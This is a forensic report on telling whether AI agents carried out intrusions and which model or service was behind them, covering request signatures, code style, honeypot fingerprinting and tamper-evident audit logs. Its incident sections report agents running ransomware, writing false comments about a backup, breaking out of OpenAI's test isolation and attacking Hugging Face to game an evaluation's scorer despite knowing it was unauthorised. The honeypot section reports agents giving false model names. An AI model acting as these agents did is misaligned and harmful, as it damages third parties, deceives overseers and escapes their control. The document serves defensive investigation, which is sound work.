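Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. A signature from OpenAI's agent, reproduced in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, was valid for an hour.

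A nonce is a value that the signer should use only once. A site that records the nonces it receives can reject a request that reuses one. The draft leaves this check to each site. Cloudflare does not run the check, which is why it prefers such a short expiry time.

An expired signature is still useful to an investigator, because the mathematical check still works for anyone who has the public key. The signing time comes from the signer's own clock, so the investigator should compare the signature's times with the arrival time in the server's log.

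### Which agents sign their requests

As of late 2026, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for users. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service where customers run their own agents. *The age of agents* lists Goose, from the payments company Block, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser among the first agents that Cloudflare classed as signed.

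Meta seems to have started signing requests more recently. Starting around 12 October, the security company DataDome noticed signatures on a small number of requests from Meta's Muse assistant, as Rijo reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). Meta had not announced the change by the end of that month.

Many AI agents don't sign their requests. Castle, which sells fraud-detection software, tested four agents, and only OpenAI's signed. Browserbase has since started signing. The other two, Skyvern and Perplexity's Comet, did not identify themselves in any way during the tests. CHEQ, another security company, says signing is common among crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk, but still immature among agents that act for consumers.

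Staying anonymous has a practical benefit for agents, because many sites block them by name. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 5.7% of popular sites refused a bot whose name belonged to no known company. Sites refused well-known AI agents far more often, and about three-quarters of those refusals were tied to the agent's name.

Most agents that sign their web requests are products whose maker also runs the browser. When an operator connects their own harness to a model, the requests come from the operator's machine. The model's provider supplies the text of each request but doesn't send it, so the provider can't sign it. The operator could sign the requests, but a malicious one is unlikely to, so requests from an agent attacking the firm will probably be unsigned.

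### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on the example request is strong evidence that someone used a private key whose public half agent.example had published, though that person may have stolen the key. It is much stronger evidence than the name a visitor gives for itself, which anyone can type. But as CHEQ points out, anyone with a domain can publish keys and sign with them. A signature from an unknown domain may lead only to whoever registered it, while one from OpenAI's published address leads to a company with customer records.

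Even a signature from a well-known company usually doesn't identify the customer. Amazon signs AgentCore's traffic with a key for the whole service, although it plans to give customers their own. With a browser service such as Browserbase, the platform signs the requests, but somebody else directs the agent. The firm could learn from the signature which company to contact, but not which of its customers had used the browser.

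Cloudflare argues in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that servers see the intermediary but not the user, a problem it wants to address. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), a site can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent. If attack requests carried such an ID, it could give the provider a much better starting point than the agent's name alone.

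A signed agent's name also does not prove that an AI model was at work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. The software that sends the request signs it in the same way whether a model or a fixed list of instructions chose the page.

A signature also doesn't show why the agent acted. Castle notes that one user might send OpenAI's agent to complete a purchase, while another might use it to guess passwords. The agent's requests would carry valid signatures in both cases. They would also carry valid signatures if an honest user's agent had followed a hidden instruction on a web page.

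### Trace headers in authorised tests

Companies also pay for attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The requests in such a test can look exactly like those in a real intrusion, so some testing tools add a trace header, a label that lets defenders recognise the test in their logs.

Palo Alto Networks' *Dedicated Trace Header in Outbound AI Red Teaming Requests* describes a product that tests AI systems and labels every request it sends, including those that only profile the target or confirm that it is reachable. The label is a header named `x-airs-red-teaming-trace-id`, which contains a long random identifier. Security staff can search for the header to separate the test from real threats, and use the identifier to match a request with other records.

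The header is unsigned, so anyone can add it to a request. Its presence alone doesn't prove that the request came from Palo Alto Networks or that the firm receiving it agreed to a test. The firm should ask whoever arranges its security tests for the dates, the targets and, if the tester kept them, the identifiers. A random identifier that also appears in the tester's records for the same minute is good evidence that the request came from the tester, because an outsider would be very unlikely to guess it. Until someone makes that comparison, the firm should label the requests as a possible test and keep them in its logs.

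No comparable figures are available for false trace headers, but there are some for another unsigned label, the name a crawler gives in its `User-Agent` header. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) estimates impersonation from one institution's web logs. If at least 90% of the visits under a crawler's name came from one network, the researchers treated visits from other networks as probable impersonation. By that measure, 381 of 15,132 visits under the name of Baidu's crawler (2.5%) and 33 of 9,103 under the name of Google's (0.4%) were suspect.

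These rates are probably too low for the web as a whole, because the institution may already have blocked some impostors. The method can also misclassify a real crawler that uses a second network or an impostor that shares the main one. Even a low rate among all visitors wouldn't make the label trustworthy in an intrusion, where the sender has a stronger motive to use a false name.

### Signed credentials on files

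The main signed label for files is the C2PA credential, also called a Content Credential. It records where a file came from. For an image, it might state that an AI system generated it, which software was involved and what edits followed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard.

The software that creates the credential computes a hash of the file's contents and puts it in the record with these statements. It then signs the record and attaches a certificate that names the signer. A program that checks the credential verifies the signature, checks that the certificate is trusted and recomputes the hash. If all three checks pass, the named signer's key signed those statements and the contents have not changed since. The statements could still be false, because the signature only shows who vouched for them.

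C2PA credentials are most common on images, video and audio, whose file formats can store them. A script is normally plain text, with no separate place for metadata. A provider could supply the credential as a second file, but an agent's harness usually receives the code as text and saves only that text. Copying the code into another file also leaves the credential behind. A web request normally has no file that could carry a credential. The firm is therefore unlikely to find one on the script or the requests, but any images or PDFs that the attacker left on the server would be worth checking.

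A watermark survives copying better than a signature does because it stays in the text when someone pastes it elsewhere. A signature usually fails after any change to the signed content, but the risk of a false match is negligible if the method is sound.

A watermark is evidence about which company's model produced the text, while a signature on a request is evidence about which service sent it. If an agent service uses another company's model, the watermark and the signature can correctly identify different companies.

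### Checking the 400 requests

The firm may not be able to tell whether the 400 requests were signed. An ordinary server log records the sender's address, the time, the page, the result and the visitor's stated name, but not the signature headers. If a company such as Cloudflare handles the site's traffic, the firm should ask that company whether it kept the headers or the result of any signature check.

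If the firm has the full headers and finds no signatures, it learns almost nothing about whether an AI agent sent the requests. If investigators start with a 50% chance that one did, and assume that 10% of such agents would sign their requests and no other program would, the absence of signatures lowers that chance only to about 47%. For attackers' agents, 10% is probably too high, so the real change would be smaller.

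If all 400 requests have valid signatures from a known agent service, the firm can contact that company directly. It should send the headers exactly as recorded, because a nonce or signature could identify a request more precisely than its timestamp. The firm should also save a dated copy of the public key as soon as possible. Services replace their keys, and the sample key in Meunier and Major's draft is valid for only 30 days. Without the old key, the firm may be unable to repeat the check later.

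The firm should then compare the signed parts with the payloads. If 400 different requests share one signature that covers only the domain, the key's owner may have signed just one of them, and someone else could have sent the rest. A separate signature on each request, covering the full address, would be much stronger evidence that the key's owner sent them all, at least where the payload is in the address.

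If only 20 of the 400 requests have valid signatures from Google-Agent, the firm can link those 20 to Google's service. It can't tell from the signatures alone whether the other 380 came from the same agent, because Google signs only some of that agent's requests. To connect them, the firm would need other evidence, such as a shared login session on its own website or an unsigned request that uses information only a signed one had obtained.

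## Recognising AI involvement when there is no mark

If the firm finds no watermark in the script and no signatures on the requests, its investigators can still examine the code's style and the sender's behaviour.

### A zero-day exploit in textbook style

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the second check at login, on a popular open-source system administration tool. The attacker also needed a valid username and password. Criminal groups planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

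Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The script was full of docstrings (notes that explain what each part of a Python program does) that read like teaching material. They included a severity score, on the standard CVSS scale, that Google concluded a model had invented. The script also had detailed help menus and a neat set of colour codes for its screen output, in a textbook format that Google considers typical of the code in models' training data.

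Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not say which model it was. It also did not name the attackers or the affected tool, according to SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild*.

The script's style is much stronger evidence about who wrote it than about who found the flaw, because a person could find a flaw and then have a model write the exploit. Google's case for AI involvement in the discovery also depends on the type of flaw. A programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's login rules. Conventional tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe input. Google's analysts consider advanced models good at spotting such contradictions, but skilled people find them too.

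### Why style can mislead

Google published no figures on how often the same signs appear in exploits that people write, so its "high confidence" is a judgement, not a measured error rate. Suppose thorough docstrings appear in 80% of model-written exploits and 20% of human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of 4, and help menus and coloured output appear at the same rates. If these features were independent, a script with all three would have a ratio of 64. But a programmer who writes thorough docstrings is also more likely to write a help menu, so the true ratio might be much closer to 4. The invented severity score could be stronger evidence than all the other signs, because a person has little reason to make one up.

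Models learned this style from tutorials and textbooks that people wrote, and a programmer who studied them may write the same way. A person may also add help menus to a tool because several criminals plan to share it. In other cases, a model may only have tidied and commented code that a person wrote. Plain code without comments isn't evidence of a human author either, since models can write that too.

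Google Threat Intelligence Group found that two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain harmless filler, probably generated by an AI model, to hide the harmful code. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Comments in CANFAIL mark which blocks of code are unused, which suggests that the attacker asked a model for filler. An examiner who judged such a file by its overall style would mostly be judging the filler, and somebody else could have written the harmful code.

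Features such as docstrings and help menus seldom show which model wrote a script, because many models produce them. These features also don't show that an agent carried out the attack, since a person can run a script that a model wrote weeks earlier. Investigators need evidence of how the attack unfolded to tell whether an agent carried it out.

### JadePuffer and the 31-second correction

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model agent ran from start to finish. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for whoever operated the agent. The agent broke into a server that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the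 victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

Sysdig captured more than 600 different attack payloads. Many were short, single-use commands, yet they were full of comments explaining the purpose of each step and why some databases were more valuable targets than others. This is better stylistic evidence than Google had, because a person has little reason to annotate a command that nobody will read again.

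The timing of one correction is more persuasive evidence of AI involvement. At 19:34:36 the agent tried and failed to log in to an administrator account it had just created. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and recreated it with a correctly generated password record, and the next login worked.

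Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. An ordinary program could have reacted even faster, but only if its author had foreseen that failure. The agent also corrected other mistakes in ways that fitted their causes. For example, when a storage server replied in a different data format from the one requested, the next payload could read the new format. A programmer could easily have prepared one such fallback, but is unlikely to have prepared the right one for so many different failures.

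The corrections don't rule out that a person supervised the agent or gave it information. The agent used the database's administrator password, and Sysdig never saw where the agent got it, so the operator could have supplied it.

Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read ordinary text on the target and responded with an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. These responses could be the best evidence, because a simple scanner does not understand prose. But Clark doesn't publish the text or the action, so outsiders can't judge how specific the responses were.

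The last piece of evidence is a Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, so a model might have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions, and the operator might control it. Sysdig could not tell which explanation was right without seeing the agent's instructions. Clark counts the address among four independent lines of evidence for an AI-driven attack, but it adds very little while both explanations are still possible.

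The comments in the payloads were also unreliable as a record of events. According to one, the agent had already backed up the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had copied anything there. Clark does not name a model, harness or account. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported a follow-up campaign less than three weeks later, so investigators can evidently link attacks before they know who is behind them.

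### Unit 42's campaigns and one attacker's exposed files

The November report by Dekel and Fakterman describes agents that used standard hacking tools but left distinct traces. Unit 42 measured pace, among other things. According to Faisal, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a human was in control. The agent that ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes averaged one every 10.5 seconds. A median and an average aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is smaller than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. A change of pace might help investigators find when a person handed over to an agent.

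In another case, from September 2026, Unit 42 judged with high confidence that AI had generated the attacker's custom scripts, because of stylistic elements in their user interface. A person could have designed the same interface, but Unit 42 also observed parallel calls to several AI agents, and structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions. The calls are direct evidence that the attacker's system used a model.

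The most complete direct evidence came from the case Unit 42 reported in July 2026, in which an attacker's agent accidentally started a file server in its own home directory. According to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, the directory contained access keys for online services, exploit scripts, target lists, command history and full session logs. Unit 42 established from the session logs and configuration files that the attacker had mainly used the model DeepSeek in the open-source harness Hermes Agent during the attack phase.

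The attacker had also tested the models Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and had tried Anthropic's Claude Code. The logs contained only ten interactions with Claude Code, mostly to check the connection. An investigator with only a list of installed tools might have concluded that Claude Code was used in the attacks. Unit 42 could not confirm that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex, because no conversation log existed.

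Even when investigators know the harness, it may be unclear how much the AI did by itself. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (12 November 2026) identifies the harness as Cairn, an open-source agent framework. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) appears to cover the same campaign, which it describes as 25 operations that human operators ran against at least 19 organisations. This is compatible with the "autonomous AI" in Unit 42's title, because a person can choose the target and start an agent that then works alone. Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten of the organisations, but could not link every operation to a specific target.

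### Decoys that draw out a model's name and habits

Few attackers expose their session logs. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify an agent's model and harness using only what it sends to its target. They built honeypots, decoy services set up for attackers to find. To get something valuable from one, such as login credentials, an agent has to respond in ways that help to identify it.

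The researchers define how much a single step in a decoy reveals. They take two configurations, each a model in a particular harness, and calculate the total variation distance between their responses:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two configurations give response x. The step's score is the average distance over all pairs of configurations. It is 0 if all configurations give each response with the same probability, and 1 if no two ever give the same response.

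Suppose the step is a login, and one agent tries the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another tries each half the time. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. If both agents were equally likely beforehand, an investigator who saw one login attempt could pick the right one at most 60% of the time. A request for free text can produce a much larger distance, because models favour different answers among the many possible ones. Nobody can calculate the exact distance for a real decoy, so the researchers refined their designs by running simulated attacks.

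One decoy imitates a server that holds access keys for electrical substations. To open a session, an agent must state which model it uses. It must then write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the change before it receives the keys. Another decoy imitates an internal desk that approves changes to computer systems, and requests similar information.

To compare the texts, the software breaks words into strings of two to five characters and gives more weight to the strings that are rarer overall. It combines all the text from one attack into a profile and picks the known model whose stored profile is most similar. The software needs only a few recorded attacks by a new model to add it.

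Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in three popular open-source agent harnesses, on seven kinds of task, such as gaining access or collecting passwords. Random guessing would identify the right model about 7% of the time.

| Evidence used | Substation decoy | Change-desk decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Text only | 45% | 54% |
| Text only, with a new kind of task | 36% | 54% |
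| Text only, with a new harness | 41% | 51% |
| Declared name, or text if there was no valid name | 91% | 92% |

The overall accuracy of about 90% therefore comes mostly from agents naming the model they run on. Their writing is useful evidence, but on its own it was enough to identify the right model only about half the time.

The declared names also need careful handling, because the agent gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. In 25% of runs, it gave both a true name and a false one. False names were usually placeholders or models that companies no longer offer. Agents using 13 of the 15 models gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, although none of them was using that model. In one run, an agent using Grok 4.6 identified itself in 69 different ways and gave its correct name only once.

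The first model name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. The researchers raised this to 89% by taking the first answer that had the right format, referred to an actual model and was not on a list of common false answers. Without such checks, finding "Claude" or "GPT-4o" in an ordinary server log is very weak evidence of which model was involved.

When the researchers told agents to conceal their identity, the names the agents declared became almost useless for identifying them, but their wording still identified them nearly as well as before. A declared name is therefore worth checking against the agent's writing before anyone relies on it.

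Asking for the information openly, as part of a service's normal procedure, worked much better than hiding an instruction to the model in the decoy. In a comparison with five models, agents gave the correct name in 14 of 15 runs when the normal procedure asked for it, and in none of 30 runs that used a well-known form of prompt injection. Every agent that received the hidden instruction recognised it as an injection during the attack, and many then concluded that they were in a trap.

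### Identifying the harness

Another decoy identifies the harness without prompting the agent to name it. Harnesses control what input a model receives and how long its commands can run, and both can affect the requests that reach a target.

For example, some harnesses hide the middle of a password before passing a web page to the model. If the agent later tries to log in with the shortened password, the way it was shortened can reveal which harness the agent uses. The decoy also delays one reply for 150 seconds, because harnesses differ in how long they wait before giving up on a slow command. It also offers several checks that a model might request together. Some harnesses run such requests at the same time, so they overlap at the decoy, while others run them one at a time.

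Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules using the source code of about twenty harnesses, then tested the rules on four of those harnesses. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the identification rested on a sign that only one harness could explain, and all of those answers were correct. The remaining correct answers depended on weaker signs that the model could have produced itself, for example by setting its own time limit. The result for Claude Code is also less certain than the others because the researchers ran it with only one model, Claude Opus 5, which they did not test in any other harness.

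The firm's existing log could contain a few of these signs, such as overlapping requests or a regular delay before each retry. But an ordinary web server doesn't hold a reply for 150 seconds or show visitors passwords of different shapes, so the log would lack most of the evidence the decoy collects.

### When the attacker's model is not on the list

Ediga and Chattopadhyay's Trace (2026) achieved higher accuracy. As Pasquini and colleagues describe it, Trace identifies a model's family from the commands an agent runs on a honeypot. It named the correct family in 98% of sessions, but its test was easier because it used seven models, each from a different family, in one scenario like those in hacking competitions, and the test sessions were of the same kind as the training sessions. The Shibboleth tests included closely related models, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and varied the attackers'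 tasks. Shibboleth identified GLM-5.3 from text alone in only 21% of runs.

Both figures come from closed-set tests, in which the right answer was always among the candidates. In an open-set test, some sessions come from models that the classifier was not trained on, and it should label those sessions "unknown".

A closed-set classifier always attributes code to one of the models it was trained to recognise, even if a different model wrote it. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on those models, but 40 of 100 real attacks use code from other models. It correctly attributes 54 of the 60 attacks that use code from recognised models, and misattributes the other 6 and all 40 from other models. Its accuracy across the 100 attacks is therefore 54%, and its output doesn't show which attributions are wrong.

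Now suppose it can answer "unknown", and does so for half the attacks by unfamiliar models and a tenth of those by familiar ones. It then names a model for 74 attacks and gets about 49 of them (66%) right, which is an improvement but still leaves a third of the names wrong.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran both kinds of test on agents that browsed Wikipedia and Amazon. They recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them for 14 models in the same harness. The closed-set test gave F1 scores of up to 96%. F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model.

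The open-set results were much weaker. This test left each model out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier could separate its sessions from those of the known models. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify in the closed-set test, but it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when it was the unknown model. A classifier can therefore mistake a model it wasn't trained on for another one, even if that model would be easy to recognise after training.

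Pasquini and colleagues call their text classifier open-set, meaning that they can add new models without retraining it. The version they tested returns the closest known model, so it would misidentify a model that isn't in its database. This problem doesn't arise when an agent names its own model. In a small live deployment, one of their decoys recorded an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been part of the experiments. The researchers could check such answers in their own tests, but nobody could independently check this one.

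An unfamiliar harness can cause similar problems. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one browsing harness and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to near chance, although training on both restored most of it. The text classifier in *Say Shibboleth* lost at most four percentage points with a new harness, probably because the model chooses the words, while the harness strongly influences clicks and timing. If an investigator doesn't know the harness, a paragraph of the agent's writing is probably better evidence of which model was used than a record of its actions on a website.

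*Say Shibboleth* uses a fairly realistic set of candidate models. It includes versions of all five models that Unit 42's July attacker used or tested for autonomous work: DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. It covers the strongest commercial models less well, because many of them refused the attack tasks. No list of candidates stays complete for long, because developers often release new versions and an attacker can modify an open-weight model privately.

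### What the firm can learn from its own evidence

The firm has a reasonable chance of establishing whether an AI model was involved. Its investigators should check the server log for what followed each failed request. If the next requests repeatedly fixed the specific cause of the failure within seconds, that would be better evidence of an agent than tidy docstrings in the script. The investigators could then report that a model probably wrote the script or directed the requests, and list the observations behind that judgement. They should not give a percentage probability without error rates from similar cases.

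Identifying the model is harder, because the firm had no decoy in place during the break-in and the 400 requests contain little free writing. The firm could install a decoy in case the attacker returns. Researchers could also run likely models and harnesses against a copy of the firm's website and compare the results with the log. The closest match would give the firm a lead on which provider to contact first. The classifier used for the comparison should allow "none of these" as an answer, and it should be tested on some models that were not in its training data to show how often it picks the wrong one.

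Neither style nor behaviour identifies an account, because two customers who use the same model in the same harness may leave almost the same traces. An exposed file can identify one if it contains an access key for a model service, since the provider can look up the account that the key belongs to. However, the attacker may have stolen the key from another victim. JadePuffer's agent searched the Langflow server for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini keys to steal.

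The firm's evidence can also show part of what the agent did, but investigators should not treat comments in the script as a record of what happened, as JadePuffer's claim about a backup shows. If the firm finds a comment saying that the agent copied the customer database, it still has to look for the database query and the outgoing data.

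## Recording what an agent did

The firm's script and server log show only what reached its server. To learn what instructions the agent had, what else it tried and what it did with the results, investigators need an audit log kept while the agent was working.

### What a useful log contains

A good log lets someone who was not there follow each step from an instruction to its effect, but no single party can record every step first-hand.

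| What to record | What it helps to establish | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including any that the harness adds | What the operator asked for | Operator; provider, in the form the model received |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model acted, and how to repeat the run | Provider |
| Model output, including reasoning and tool calls | What the agent tried to do | Provider and operator |
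| Tool calls that ran, and their results | What the agent actually did | Operator; target's owner, for calls that reached the target |
| Changes at the target | Whether an attempt worked | Target's owner |
| Accounts, access keys and logins | Whose access the agent used | Each party, for its own system |
| Times and session numbers | How the records fit together | Each party, by its own clock |

Suppose a provider's session log contains a command to download a customer list. The harness's log can show whether the command ran, and the target's log can show whether the server sent the list. An investigator with only the session log should write that the agent tried to download the list.

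Each log entry should record the model version, because operators often request a model by a general name that the provider may later assign to a newer version. If one agent can start others, each entry should also identify the agent that acted and the one that started it. Without those identifiers, a log of 400 requests can't show whether one agent sent them all or twenty agents sent twenty each.

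### How a hash chain exposes later changes

An operator under suspicion has a reason to delete entries from a log, and an intruder who controls a server may be able to edit the server's own log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function H, whose output changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. The software computes a hash for each entry from that entry and the hash before it:

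h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Here is a log with three entries, before and after someone alters the second. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| | Original entry | Hash | Altered entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:08 Agent requests customer list | 7c1e | (unchanged) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:09 Server sends 5,000 records | a904 | 14:02:09 Server refuses request | e36b |
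| 3 | 14:02:15 Agent ends session | 51d8 | (unchanged) | 0f72 |

The third entry has the same words in both versions, but its hash differs because it is computed partly from the second entry's hash. Any change to an earlier entry therefore changes the final hash.

A hash chain offers no protection if one person controls both the entries and the hashes, because that person can alter the log and recompute the whole chain to match. Someone else has to hold the final hash. If the operator had sent 51d8 to an auditor that afternoon, the auditor could later recompute the chain, get 0f72 and know that the log had changed. The auditor would also notice if someone had removed the last entry, since the log would then end in a904. Entries written since the operator last sent a hash don't have this protection, so it helps to send one often.

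A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness had recorded "Server refuses request" from the start, the chain would have preserved that false entry. It also can't show that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the hashes. Investigators can discover either problem only by comparing the log with a record that someone else kept, such as the target's list of the data it sent.

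The firm can compute a hash of its server log now and give it to the police, which would show that nobody changed the log afterwards. But the attacker broke into the server that held the log and may have edited the log before anyone copied it. If a network company or a separate machine also recorded the traffic, the firm should compare the two records before relying on the count of 400 requests.

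### The Hugging Face intrusion, as the victim saw it

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and the company whose agents broke in have both published accounts of the intrusion, as has a team of outside investigators. Each account is based on different records.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. It could not tell whether the agents ran on a company's hosted model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model without safeguards. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

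Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

Much of this detail came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, run by a customer of another company and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and then matched the logged actions to commands and to events in Hugging Face's own platform logs. The figure of 17,613 includes only the actions they could recover, so the true total may be higher.

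The staff used AI models to read all this material. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face estimates it would usually take days. The model deciphered most of the payloads the agents had encrypted.

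The combined logs gave Hugging Face a good picture of what had happened on its systems. For example, it could tell that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to tests of AI models' hacking skills. But the logs did not contain the agents' instructions, an account with an AI provider or a reliable count of the agents. The timeline refers to "the agent" throughout, although hundreds had taken part.

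### What OpenAI had recorded and overlooked

On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, and on a more powerful unreleased model.

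OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes several earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The same server failed on 4 July under the load from the agents, and responders found the next day that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered. By 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

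OpenAI did not connect any of this with Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's staff shut down the ExploitGym runs after another alert, but they still saw no link.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that this had already happened. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

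The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated attackers can steal the same password. The server name was more specific, but an attacker could have used it to mislead investigators. All three matches together were much harder to explain as coincidence or deception. OpenAI had the transcripts of its agents and Hugging Face had the evidence of the damage, but neither could identify the source of the intrusion until they compared their records.

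OpenAI's records also go back further than Hugging Face's. They show agents using exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, more than six weeks before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. An investigation that began with Hugging Face's July logs would probably have missed the May activity.

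The dates for the outside sandbox differ less. The first action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 on 9 July, but OpenAI puts the agents' first successful code execution there at 08:30. The two accounts may still be consistent, because Hugging Face also counted the agents' submissions to a test that ran on the sandbox. Investigators need to know what each party counted as an action before they combine two timelines.

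### Why the agents did it

The most detailed evidence about the agents' motives is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

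OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on the board and that about 700 later took part in the attack. The unreleased model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

Many of the agents had been trying to solve impossible tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret value, but some of the flaws can't be used that way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among them.

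The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret values without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They began looking for information about the scorer, and some thought they might find it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the values they already had.

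Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents had a slightly different motive, which was to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report also emphasises solutions. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. Hugging Face was right that the agents wanted to cheat, but its logs contained too little of their reasoning to show how they hoped to do it.

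The transcripts also contain evidence of what the agents knew. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and some had ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, though none did.

### How complete were the transcripts?

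To check its evidence for gaps, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that had posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent history.

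The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but not the times of individual actions. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI could supply exact times. The estimates are good enough to order events over several days, but they are a weak basis for matching one action to one line in a victim's server log.

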